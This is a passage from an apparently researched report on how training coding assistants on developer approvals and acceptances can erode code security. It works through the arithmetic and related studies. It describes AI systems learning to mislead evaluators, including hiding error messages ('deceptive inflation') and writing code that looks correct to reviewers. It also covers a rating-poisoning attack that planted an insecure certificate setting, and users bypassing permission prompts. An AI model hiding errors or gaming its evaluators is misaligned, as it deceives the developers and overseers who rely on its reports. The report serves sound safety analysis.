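That decline is what habituation would produce, but it may have other causes. People who approve everything quickly might reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group could contain more of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, and habituation during the session can't account for most of those approvals. Some testers may have brought the habit from their own work, and others may not have understood the command.

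The test setting probably mattered too. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they either felt safe or wanted to finish the task. But Anthropic's testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published these figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check.

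Independent evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

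People don't treat every request alike, though. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These figures are self-reported, and the approvals in Anthropic's experiment suggest that people may overstate how closely they look. But the figures support asking for approval of a few consequential actions and letting routine ones proceed.

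### How little an approval reveals

The two sets of figures from Anthropic allow a rough calculation of what an approval is worth as feedback. Assume that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that reviewers approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, and that they approve 97% of the others. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is then:

(0.001 × 0.864) / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.00089

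That is about one in 1,120, compared with one in 1,000 before the review, so the company has learned almost nothing about danger from the approval.

Refusals are only slightly better training data. Reviewers in this example refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of the rest, and fewer than one refusal in 200 concerns a dangerous command. Reviewers may have refused the others because the agent was doing the wrong task or tried to install a package they didn't want. Training on refusals would mostly teach the agent about those preferences.

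Some systems, such as Hedwig, which Salerno and colleagues review, already use developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for further input. This could prevent many unnecessary interruptions. But if a developer has stopped reading the prompts, the system may wrongly learn that they are happy for the agent to proceed. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools avoid treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. They also recommend that tools record whether a developer who refuses is rejecting a single action or the whole approach.

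In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Training an agent to please these users would reward it for asking less often.

The 39% figure for plans is more hopeful. A plan describes what the agent will build, which the developer usually understands better than an individual command. Plans also come up less often, and rejecting one changes the result. Most of the rejected plans may have had nothing to do with security, so the figure shows that people are paying attention, but not that they would notice a vulnerability.

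An assistant could use that attention by putting the security decision into the plan. For the customer search, the plan might include the line "Only signed-in staff will be able to search customers." A developer who knows the shop can tell whether that is right without understanding how the permission check works. None of these studies tested whether developers would catch a missing check in a plan.

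### Offering safer code first

Secure defaults change what developers find or receive, so that the easiest choice is also a safe one. Research on this began before AI assistants, with the websites developers copied code from.

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, studied nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any option. They found that 99.37% of the insecure cryptographic examples on Stack Overflow had a similar but secure alternative for the same purpose. Their system used a neural network to identify insecure examples, warn about them and point to secure ones. This gave developers a usable replacement, which many lack when they read a warning. In a user study, the advice significantly helped developers make better choices.

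Two years later, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags removed the need for a warning by reordering Google's search results so that relevant pages with secure code came higher. Developers didn't have to notice the change, understand it or agree with it. Those who used the new order submitted more secure and more functional code than those who used Google's original order.

The same researchers had found that people clicked on insecure results more often. A search engine that learned only from clicks could therefore have kept insecure pages near the top. The improvement came from adding a security judgement to the ranking, which developers' clicks would not have provided.

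A coding assistant can do something similar by generating several working answers and offering the secure one. For the customer search, developers would see only the parameterised query. They would probably accept it as readily as the joined one, and the log would then contain a secure example without anyone having to think about SQL injection.

### Libraries that make the safe choice easy

The design of defaults can matter a lot in cryptographic libraries. Nadi and colleagues, cited by Jost and colleagues, found that Java developers were confident about choosing the right cryptographic concept but struggled with the low-level functions that implement it. These developers needed functions for whole tasks, such as "store this password". In an experiment cited by Yardim and colleagues, ten developers had trouble with a password-hashing function because they had to choose its security parameters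 themselves.

In Yardim and colleagues' experiment, the freelancers could choose any hash function, and most chose either bcrypt or SHA-256, so their submissions allow a direct comparison of the two. Bcrypt is made for passwords, and its libraries normally generate the salt and repeat the hashing many times. SHA-256 is a fast, general-purpose function, so the developer has to add both protections. The scores below come from the final submissions.

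| Function | People | What the developer had to add | Security score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bcrypt | 43 | Usually nothing | 6 for 41 people, and 4 and 5 for the other two |
| SHA-256 | 16 | A random salt and repeated hashing | 2 for 12 people, and 3 to 6 for the other four |

All 12 people who scored 2 had left out the salt. The freelancers chose their own functions, so those who picked bcrypt may have known more. But one student in the researchers' laboratory study, who was unfamiliar with salting, copied bcrypt code from ChatGPT and still stored a salted password because the library handled the salting.

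A default protects developers only if its values are secure. The freelancer who scored 5 with bcrypt had used PostgreSQL's built-in version with its default of 64 rounds of hashing, but the scoring scheme required at least 1,024. Developers who trust a weak default end up with weak code and have little reason to look further.

Developers may not use even a good function if they have to opt in to it. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) notes that cryptographic frameworks make secure password storage opt-in, but developers who haven't been prompted to think about security don't see that the task needs it. Secure storage has to be the default, because making the function easier to call doesn't solve this problem.

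Current models often provide secure defaults already. For password hashing, Rashidi found that models scored near the top of the security scale and old Stack Overflow answers at the bottom. A typical model answer used a purpose-built function with a separate salt for each user, while the representative human answer used a fast general-purpose hash. A developer who accepts the model's answer gets the better function without needing to know why it is better.

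That advantage disappears if the function doesn't run. The student in Yardim and colleagues' laboratory study who couldn't load bcrypt ended up with an unsalted hash. Yet Java includes PBKDF2, which is suited to passwords, and another student used it with code from ChatGPT and scored 5.5. The assistant could have met the request for no extra libraries without using a much weaker method.

### Repairs and standing instructions

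Some protections fall between a warning and a default because they prepare most of the fix for the developer. GitHub offers three features that differ in how much of the fix they prepare. Security alerts warn a project's maintainers that a library they use has a known vulnerability. Security updates open a pull request that upgrades the library. Code scanning runs a static analyser over the project's own code.

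*The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* (2023) examined security-related commits over the full history of more than 50,000 repositories and used changes over time to estimate the effects of three security features. All three had a significant positive effect, but the sizes differed greatly. This is good evidence that developers respond to security tools in ordinary projects, outside an experiment. However, the study counted security work, so it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

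An automatic repair can also produce more useful feedback than an ordinary suggestion. When maintainers merge a security update, the record includes the old version, the new version and the reason for the change, so a model can learn which version was safer. When a developer accepts a parameterised query during normal work, the log contains no such comparison.

Teams can set defaults for their own assistants too. OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, recommends custom instruction files that tell an assistant to consider security. Someone writes the file once, and the other developers don't have to remember to ask for secure code. A single sentence about security made a large difference to the freelancers in the password experiment, so a standing instruction is worth the small effort of trying it.

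The instruction file may complicate training, though, because it is part of the context x, so an accepted query was secure given that instruction. Training on such records may strengthen secure behaviour mainly in projects with a similar file. Engineers can check for this by comparing the code the model writes with and without the file.

Asking every user to write rules can also be unreliable. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote in advance stopped fewer overreaching actions than either manual approval or automated review of each action. People set most of these rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running.

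### Which secure behaviours feedback is likely to keep

Developer feedback can discourage a secure behaviour only if developers notice the behaviour or it gets in their way. The behaviour's visibility and friction can therefore help predict how training on that feedback will affect it. The predictions below assume that the company rewards acceptance and retention and does not reward security separately. They are inferences from how people responded to these designs, since none of the studies in this section trained a model on the responses.

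| Secure behaviour | Visibility | Friction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterising a query | Low, since ordinary searches look the same | Almost none | Likely to last |
| Using a password function already in the project | Low | Almost none | Likely to last |
| Putting a security decision in the plan | High | One decision per task | May last if developers find the plans useful |
| Warning once and supplying the repair | High | A short interruption | May last if the company rewards acceptance of the repair |
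| Using a password function that needs a new library | High if the import fails | Installation and possible errors | At risk of giving way to a weaker built-in function |
| Adding a permission check | High if the first test fails | Extra code and setup | At risk, especially when the reward comes early |
| Asking before every command | High | An interruption each time | Likely to decline, or users will turn it off |
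| Repeating a warning without a repair | High at first, then lower with habituation | Reading time and extra work | Likely to disappear first |

"Likely to last" means that developers have little reason to push the model away from the behaviour, not that their feedback protects it. If engineers also reward shorter code, and the joined query happens to be shorter in some language, even a small reward could push the model towards the joined query, because developers' reactions would barely counteract it.

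The two password functions are in different rows because friction depends on the project as well as on the code. Before training begins, engineers can reduce some of the risk by having the assistant check which libraries are installed and choose a safe function from them. They can also have it fix the code, where a fix exists, instead of repeating a warning. Some protections will still inconvenience the developer. For example, the customer search needs its permission check even if the check makes the first test fail.

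## Calculating whether feedback favours secure or insecure code

Training on feedback may weaken a secure behaviour when its friction outweighs the benefit developers see in it. A short calculation can show how much friction this takes and how far training would then move the model. It starts with a developer choosing between two versions of the same code, such as the joined query and the parameterised one.

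### From a preference to a trained model

Let v be the benefit that the developer perceives in the secure version, and c its friction. The developer's net preference for the secure version is:

d = v − c

If the developer doesn't notice the flaw, v is 0, however serious the flaw is. If the secure version is more convenient, c is negative.

People don't choose with perfect consistency, so a model of their choices has to include some randomness. The Bradley–Terry model, which engineers commonly use to fit reward models to comparisons, puts the probability of choosing the secure version at:

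1 / (1 + exp(−d))

When d is 0, developers choose each version half the time. When d is 0.4, they choose the secure one 60% of the time. We can also calculate d from developers' choices, because it is the natural logarithm of the odds that they choose the secure version. If 60 developers in 100 choose the secure version, d = ln(60/40), or about 0.4. A friction of 0.4 means that 60 developers in 100 would choose the insecure version for convenience if none of them could see a difference in security.

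A reward model fitted to enough of these choices scores the secure version d higher than the insecure one. Training then maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, whose strength is β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that does this best:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the secure version's probability by the insecure version's removes Z(x) and leaves a simple rule:

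new odds = old odds × exp(d/β)

Rafailov and colleagues' method trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it is designed to reach the same policy, so the rule applies there too.

With two versions, feedback favours insecure code whenever c is greater than v. The penalty affects only how far the model moves. Suppose d is −0.2 and the model starts by writing the secure version half the time. The secure share falls to 45% if β is 1, to 27% if β is 0.2, and to 2% if β is 0.05. Real training only approximates this policy and may stop well short of it, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than the percentages.

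### What developers saw when asked about security

CodePrefBench, a benchmark from *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), gives a rough value for v. To build its security part, the researchers took Python code that static analysers had flagged as vulnerable, had GPT-4o repair it, and ran the analysers again to confirm the repair, producing 207 pairs. Three developers from a team of 18 then judged which version in each pair was more secure. The researchers used a separate set of pairs to ask which version people would use, so the security results measure whether developers could recognise the more secure code, supposedly without convenience influencing their answers.

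The majority verdicts scored 59.7% for security, compared with 84.9% for telling correct code from incorrect code. That doesn't mean developers picked the secure version in 59.7% of pairs, because the score gives half a point for every tie. Undoing that rule shows what they decided:

| Property | Chose the better version | Saw no difference or could not decide | Chose the worse version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
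| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

The majority of developers chose the secure version in 47 of the security pairs and the insecure version in 7, and judged the two versions equally secure in the other 153. So developers usually didn't see a difference, but when they did, they were usually right about which version was more secure.

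Haste and self-doubt don't explain this. The developers spent about nine minutes on each security or efficiency task, and they rated their confidence in every security judgement as high or very high. The code itself was enough to tell the versions apart, since the language model Mistral Large 2 scored 99.5% on the same pairs. Some of the ties may have been reasonable, because static analysers flag patterns that can't be exploited in a particular program. But others were probably misses, and a few verdicts were clearly wrong. In one pair, all three developers preferred `os.popen`, which passes its text to a command shell, over a safer call that doesn't. If an attacker supplied a command where the program expected a process number, the shell would run it.

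To calculate v from these verdicts, we have to decide how to treat ties. We assume that developers judge independently, that the chance of each verdict is the same for every pair, and that developers pick at random when they see no difference. If three-way disagreements were counted as ties, the majority verdicts imply that a single developer would choose the secure version about 60% of the time, so v is about 0.4.

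Without the ties, the result is very different: the odds are 47 to 7, and v is 1.9. Bradley–Terry has no outcome for a tie, so engineers have to drop ties or split them, unless they use an extended method such as the one in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). Keeping the ties is more realistic for a coding assistant, because a developer who sees nothing wrong with the joined query accepts it, and the log records a choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the same problem in paid annotation, where some answers come from people who had no preference.

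Even 0.4 is probably too high for everyday work, because these developers had been told to think about security and could compare both versions. But they judged only which version was safer, so the benchmark may understate how strongly a developer would reject a flaw they recognised.

### Adding friction

The table below uses v = 0.4 and β = 0.2. The values of β and c are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not estimates for any product.

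| Friction c | Net preference d | Secure share after training, from 50% | Secure share after training, from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 27% | 87% |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 12% | 72% |

If secure code adds no friction, even this weak preference makes it much more common, because training repeatedly magnifies a small difference. Once friction passes 0.4, the same process makes secure code less common.

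A model that already writes secure code nearly every time loses fewer percentage points, but its users may still notice the change. With c at 0.6, the model that started at 95% secure goes from 5% insecure code to about 13%, so it writes two and a half times as many vulnerabilities. If v in ordinary work is only 0.1, a friction of 0.3 is enough for the same result.

### Visible and hidden flaws

Using a single value of v for all flaws can be badly misleading. Suppose developers always recognise 19.4% of flaws and guess about the rest. They will choose the secure version in 19.4% + 80.6%/2 = 59.7% of pairs, which matches the benchmark's score. Developers could also get that score if every flaw were slightly visible, but training on those choices would have a very different effect.

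Take a small friction of 0.1, keep β at 0.2 and start from 50% again:

| Secure share after training | Every flaw slightly visible | A fifth obvious, the rest hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaws | – | Nearly 100% |
| Hidden flaws | – | 38% |
| All flaws together | 82% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, training removes the obvious flaws. For the hidden flaws, v is 0, so only friction has an effect, and the insecure share rises from 50% to 62%. These two changes cancel out almost exactly in the overall insecure share. An evaluator who measured only that share would conclude that training had not affected security, and a developer reading the code would think security had improved.

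The benchmark fits the right-hand column better, since the developers who took part saw no difference in nearly three quarters of the pairs. The match isn't exact because pure guessing on hidden flaws would have produced more wrong answers and fewer ties. The calculation also treats each kind of flaw separately, whereas a reward model uses the same weights for all of them. The model might learn from the obvious flaws to prefer safe functions in general, which would also guard against some of the hidden flaws, or it might equally learn to recognise only the obvious ones.

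Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, provides a theory of why this happens. In that theory, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus attention multiplied by the real difference in value. With s for the preference that a developer would have after studying everything relevant, and a for the attention they actually give it:

d = a · s − c

The perceived benefit v is therefore a · s, and friction acts as a default tendency towards the insecure version. The two versions can be hard to compare because they are nearly equal (s is small) or because the difference between them is hidden (a is small). A v of 0.4 could come from a minor flaw that everyone inspects or from a flaw ten times as important that hardly anyone inspects. Xing proves that choices alone can't distinguish these cases, so a more elaborate reward model trained on the same choices can't either.

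Collecting more choices also has limits. By Xing's formula, if a · s is 0.4 and there is no friction, a company needs at least about 20 comparisons to decide which version developers favour with at most a 5% chance of error. If attention (a) drops to a tenth of that level, it needs at least about 2,000. Once friction (c) exceeds a · s, more data only makes the company more certain of the wrong answer.

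The way people compare code can even mislead a reward model when there is no friction and the majority is right every time. Consider three versions of the customer search: one with a parameterised query and a permission check, one with only the parameterised query, and one with the joined query. Suppose developers favour the safer version in each pair as follows:

| Comparison | Share choosing the safer version | Log-odds |
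|---|---|---|
| Permission check against parameterised only | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| Permission check against joined | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| Parameterised only against joined | 62% | 0.5 |

This pattern could arise because the parameterised and joined versions differ in one line, so the flaw is easier to spot than in a comparison with a longer function. A Bradley–Terry reward model has to give each version a single score. If the log contains equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for the version with the permission check, 0.33 for the parameterised query alone and 0 for the joined query. Training would then favour leaving out the permission check, although most developers preferred the version that had it.

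The numbers come from an example by Xing, who also looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes comparing chatbots. The inconsistencies were small but larger than chance would explain. Differences in attention could have caused them, but so could differences between voters or between prompts, so the votes don't prove the theory.

Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an experiment where 25 people judged the angles of bars, their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times did, because people took longer when the difference was small. Response times for code would need more careful interpretation, because a fast acceptance of the joined query may mean either that it was obviously fine or that nobody examined it.

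### Acceptance rewards and the option of showing nothing

An assistant can learn from acceptances without developers comparing suggestions. Under the simplified reward for Cursor Tab, a suggestion with acceptance probability p has an average reward of p − 0.25. If developers accept the secure version 30% of the time and the insecure version 34% of the time, the average rewards are 0.05 and 0.09. Training therefore favours the insecure version, even though both are worth showing.

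How much a gap of 0.04 matters depends on how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. A model that started by writing each version equally often would end up writing the secure one 45% of the time with a KL penalty of β = 0.2, and 12% of the time with β = 0.02. Jackson and colleagues don't mention a KL penalty in their account of Tab, so their numbers aren't enough to do this calculation for the real product.

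The Tab reward can also lead the model to stop suggesting secure code when both versions become less attractive by the same amount. That change wouldn't affect a comparison, which depends only on the difference between the versions. In Tab, showing nothing has a reward of zero, so a version is worth suggesting only if its reward is higher than that. If extra friction lowers acceptance of the secure version to 24%, its reward falls to −0.01, and the model does better by not suggesting it. The insecure version, at 34% acceptance, still has a reward of 0.09.

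An engineer can test for this by grouping suggestions by both security and acceptance rate. If many secure suggestions have acceptance rates between 20% and 25%, making them slightly easier to adopt, such as by using a library the project already has, could bring their rates back above 25%.

### When there are many possible answers

An assistant can write a function in hundreds of ways, and some insecure versions will please developers more than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact condition for this case. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. For insecure code, the trait becomes more common after training if and only if:

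average of exp(r/β) over insecure answers > average of exp(r/β) over secure answers

Both averages use the answers the model gave before training. When β is large, training changes the model only a little, and the comparison reduces to comparing the average rewards. When β is small, the exponential gives much more weight to the highest rewards, so a few very popular insecure answers can decide the outcome.

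For example, suppose every secure version of a function earns a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten insecure versions earn 0.4, and the tenth, which is unusually short and neat, earns 1.0. The insecure versions average 0.46, which is less than the secure versions earn. Starting from equal shares, training with β = 1 raises the secure share very slightly, to 50.5%. With β = 0.2, it lowers the secure share to 36%, because the model shifts towards the neat insecure version. An auditor who compared only average rewards would miss this drop, so they should also check which kind of code is most common among the highest-scoring answers.

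The opposite can also happen. If insecure answers have a 55% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten, but only a 5% chance in the tenth because their flaw is obvious, their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11. Gentle training would then favour the secure answers, even though they are more likely to lose than win in nine comparisons out of ten.

Shapira and colleagues tested the condition with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's false belief, these models scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than correct ones. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicted. This supports using the reward gap to predict the direction of change, at least when answers are selected this way.

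They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request judges the answer, as is normal with coding assistants, since that person may share the mistake in it. A developer who asks for passwords to be hashed with SHA-1, an outdated function, will probably see SHA-1 as the right answer. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, one task's original instruction named SHA-1, and a language model acting as judge favoured the insecure code because it matched the instruction. They gave the benchmark neutral instructions to avoid this, but real developers will continue to name insecure methods.

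### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a more general case, in which people judge an assistant's work without seeing everything it did. The evaluator sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. If the same events always produce the same evidence, standard training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy whose work looks best to the evaluator, whether or not that work is actually best.

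Suppose a working customer search is worth 1 unit to the shop and a missing permission check does 5 units of harm. The developer tries the search, sees the right customers and believes there is a 4% chance of a serious flaw, whether or not the code includes the check. Including the check adds 0.05 units of friction.

| Version | How good it looks | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| With the check | 1 − 0.04 × 5 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
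| Without the check | 1 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.80 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

Feedback favours the version without the check because it looks 0.05 better to the developer, although it is worth 4.95 less. Making the flaw more harmful wouldn't change the choice, since the developer would lower their expectations of both versions equally.

Lang and colleagues call this result deceptive inflation. The trained policy's work looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy's work, and the evaluator overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In their example, an assistant installs graphics software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. If users tend to assume that nothing went wrong when the log is clean, training favours hiding the errors.

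Feedback can also lead to the opposite problem, overjustification, where the assistant gives up too much to make good work visible. In another example, an assistant turns on long, unwanted logs because the user would otherwise suspect that it hadn't installed a package. A coding assistant might similarly add a paragraph about SQL injection to every parameterised query. If developers are suspicious enough, they may reward a query with this paragraph more than the same query without it. Their main theorem says that, under the same assumption about evidence, at least one of these two problems must be present whenever this kind of training produces a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy isn't one that training would have chosen.

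A company could try to correct for what developers can't see. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the training program an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, and it found the best policy in three of them, whereas ordinary training found it in none. But they prove that this correction can fail even with unlimited feedback. If two outcomes look identical to the evaluator, the evaluator's choices can't show that one is worth more than the other. For this reason, they attribute one of the three successes to luck.

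The theory fits code less neatly than it fits hidden error messages, because the joined query is visible on the screen and a developer who knows about SQL injection can see the flaw. To other developers, the line is only evidence that the search works, so the theory applies as it does to hidden error messages. It also applies literally to agents that edit many files, most of which the developer may never open.

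### Whether secure code is simply better code

The calculation so far has assumed that secure code has a practical disadvantage for the developer. But secure code is often better in other ways, which makes c negative. The parameterised query can find the name O'Reilly, while the one built by joining strings fails on the apostrophe. If developers missed the flaw entirely but the secure version had a slight practical advantage, with c at −0.1, training with β = 0.2 would still raise the secure version's share from 50% to 62%.

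*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) assumes that people prefer code with few vulnerabilities and prefer simple, concise code. These preferences agree for the parameterised query but conflict for the permission check, which adds lines. Developers may also disagree about whether they want the extra lines. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 experts compare nearly 3,000 pairs of Python solutions that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Comparing versions of a short function with few or many comments, one expert strongly preferred many and two preferred few. The study didn't measure security, but it suggests that an explanatory comment or a separate checking function could make c positive for one developer and negative for another.

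Evidence from real projects is also mixed. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined over 33,000 pull requests written by five coding agents and identified 1,293 that concerned security. The last column of the table below converts the gap in merge rates to the log-odds scale used for d.

| Agent | Security changes merged | Other changes merged | Difference in log-odds |
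|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | −0.68 |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | −0.24 |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | −0.15 |
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | +0.07 |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | +0.11 |

If a company rewarded merged pull requests, three of these agents would get less reward for security work than for other work, and two would get about the same or slightly more. The largest gap, Claude Code's, is uncertain because it is based on fewer than 70 security pull requests. The table also compares different tasks, not secure and insecure versions of the same task. Maintainers may merge fewer security changes because they are harder to get right, in which case the lower rate reflects useful caution.

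Siddiq and colleagues found that complexity and verbosity predicted rejection better than explicit security topics did. This suggests that reviewers object to long, complicated changes, and are more likely to reject security improvements that require them. The pattern may not hold for short completions, where Jiang and colleagues found that length made no significant difference to acceptance.

The objection is right about some secure behaviours and wrong about others, so an engineer has to estimate c for each behaviour. They can show developers two versions that are equally secure but differ in the amount of code, setup or delay, and record which one they accept.

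A negative c is also fragile protection. If developers choose parameterised queries because they are tidy, training rewards tidiness, and the code becomes more secure only as long as the tidy version is also the safe one. For example, the tidiest version of a function that deletes a customer's account doesn't check who is requesting the deletion.

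## Checking the calculation against models trained on user feedback

The most direct check would be to train a coding assistant on developers' acceptances alone and count the vulnerabilities in its code before and after. No such experiment appears to have been published. Companies have reported on assistants trained on real developers' feedback, but without security tests, while researchers have tested the security of models trained in other ways. The available evidence comes from related experiments, several of them about chat rather than code.

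### The nearest experiments on code

Tencent's completion model comes closest in its training data. Dong and colleagues trained it on the code that developers left in their files, and it also did better with users outside the company, whose acceptance rate rose from 25% to 38%. They considered security when preparing the training data, removing hard-coded passwords and malicious patterns, but they reported only how often developers accepted suggestions and how much of their code the model wrote. They acknowledge that the final code may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick hack. Running the old and new models on the same security tasks would have shown, with little extra work, whether the training affected the security of the suggestions.

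*The Verification Horizon* reports gains for a coding agent trained on users' reactions. Each stretch of the agent's work was labelled positive, neutral or negative, and training made the positive stretches more likely and the negative ones less likely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the agent solved 59.8% of tasks, against 54.2% for a model that only imitated the recorded sessions. The researchers also graded the agent for six kinds of fault, including misunderstanding the request and leaving things out, but security wasn't among them. A missing permission check might count as something left out, but only if the grader realised that the task needed one.

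*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) did look at insecure code, but with deliberately malicious ratings. The attack promotes a setting in a popular Python library that turns off the check on a server's certificate. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and answer with either the safe or the unsafe version, then gives a thumbs up whenever the unsafe one appears. The researchers trained a small model on 2,000 rated examples, a tenth of them from the attacker. Afterwards, the model used the unsafe setting in 60% of its solutions to open-ended requests. In a test with two options, it chose the unsafe one 53% of the time, barely above chance. Its general knowledge scores hardly changed.

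So ratings from ordinary accounts can teach a model an insecure habit that a general test won't reveal. However, these raters were rewarding the flaw itself, unlike developers who accept a joined query.

The amount of other feedback mattered little. In a companion experiment on false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects and so didn't counteract the malicious ones. The calculation works the same way because it compares secure and insecure answers to the same request. A company can't count on millions of acceptances of unrelated code to offset a small, consistent preference for one unsafe setting.

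An older experiment supports the prediction that training favours code that looks right to whoever judges it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people checking Python solutions to difficult programming problems typically wrote two or three simple tests. To imitate this checking, the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, then judged programs from before and after training. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although those programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

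The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students had to rely more on testing. Models rewarded for actual correctness did improve and misled people far less, which points to the reward rather than the training method as the cause. The experiment didn't measure security, but many vulnerabilities pass ordinary tests, so a reward like this would give a model no reason to remove them, and less readable code would make them harder for a reviewer to find.

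### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The best evidence from real users concerns Meta's general chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones users would mark with a heart. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in the training data to give the model enough examples to learn from.

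They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had a reward for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and a reward for safety (weight 0.3), both based on expert annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
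| Hearts, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million.

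Han and colleagues believe training mainly made the model's tone more cheerful. It also made the model say goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn to someone who was still typing.

The safety results are closer to the problem of secure code. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, and the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals a low score. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They left most of the data unchanged and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. If the rise in unsafe answers is real, that reward did not fully compensate for the bias.

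The paper's results section reports a safety regression, but it may not be real. The introduction describes safety as maintained, and the paper doesn't give the number of test prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts per version, a gap of 1.4 percentage points would be about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The gap would be statistically significant only with about 4,200 prompts per version.

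The cause is also uncertain. Adding a third goal reduced the other two goals' share of the total weight, with safety's share falling from 30% to 27% and then to 23%. A reward unrelated to refusals might have done the same damage. A fourth version, trained with an equally weighted but neutral reward, would have helped to separate the effect of the reduced weight from the effect of the third goal itself.

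The log-odds scale from the calculation makes the changes comparable:

| Trait | Change at weight 0.1 | Change at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "bye" | +1.03 | +1.38 |
| Unsafe answer | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| Refusal of an acceptable request | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The changes went in the directions the calculation predicts, but their sizes fit badly. Goodbyes, which users rewarded, became more common, and refusals, which they didn't reward, became slightly less common. If the weight simply multiplied the reward, tripling the weight should have tripled each change, taking the change in goodbyes from 1.03 to about 3.1. But unsafe answers did not rise any further. The other rewards worked against this one, and training chose among only four candidate answers at a time, which limits how far each step can go.

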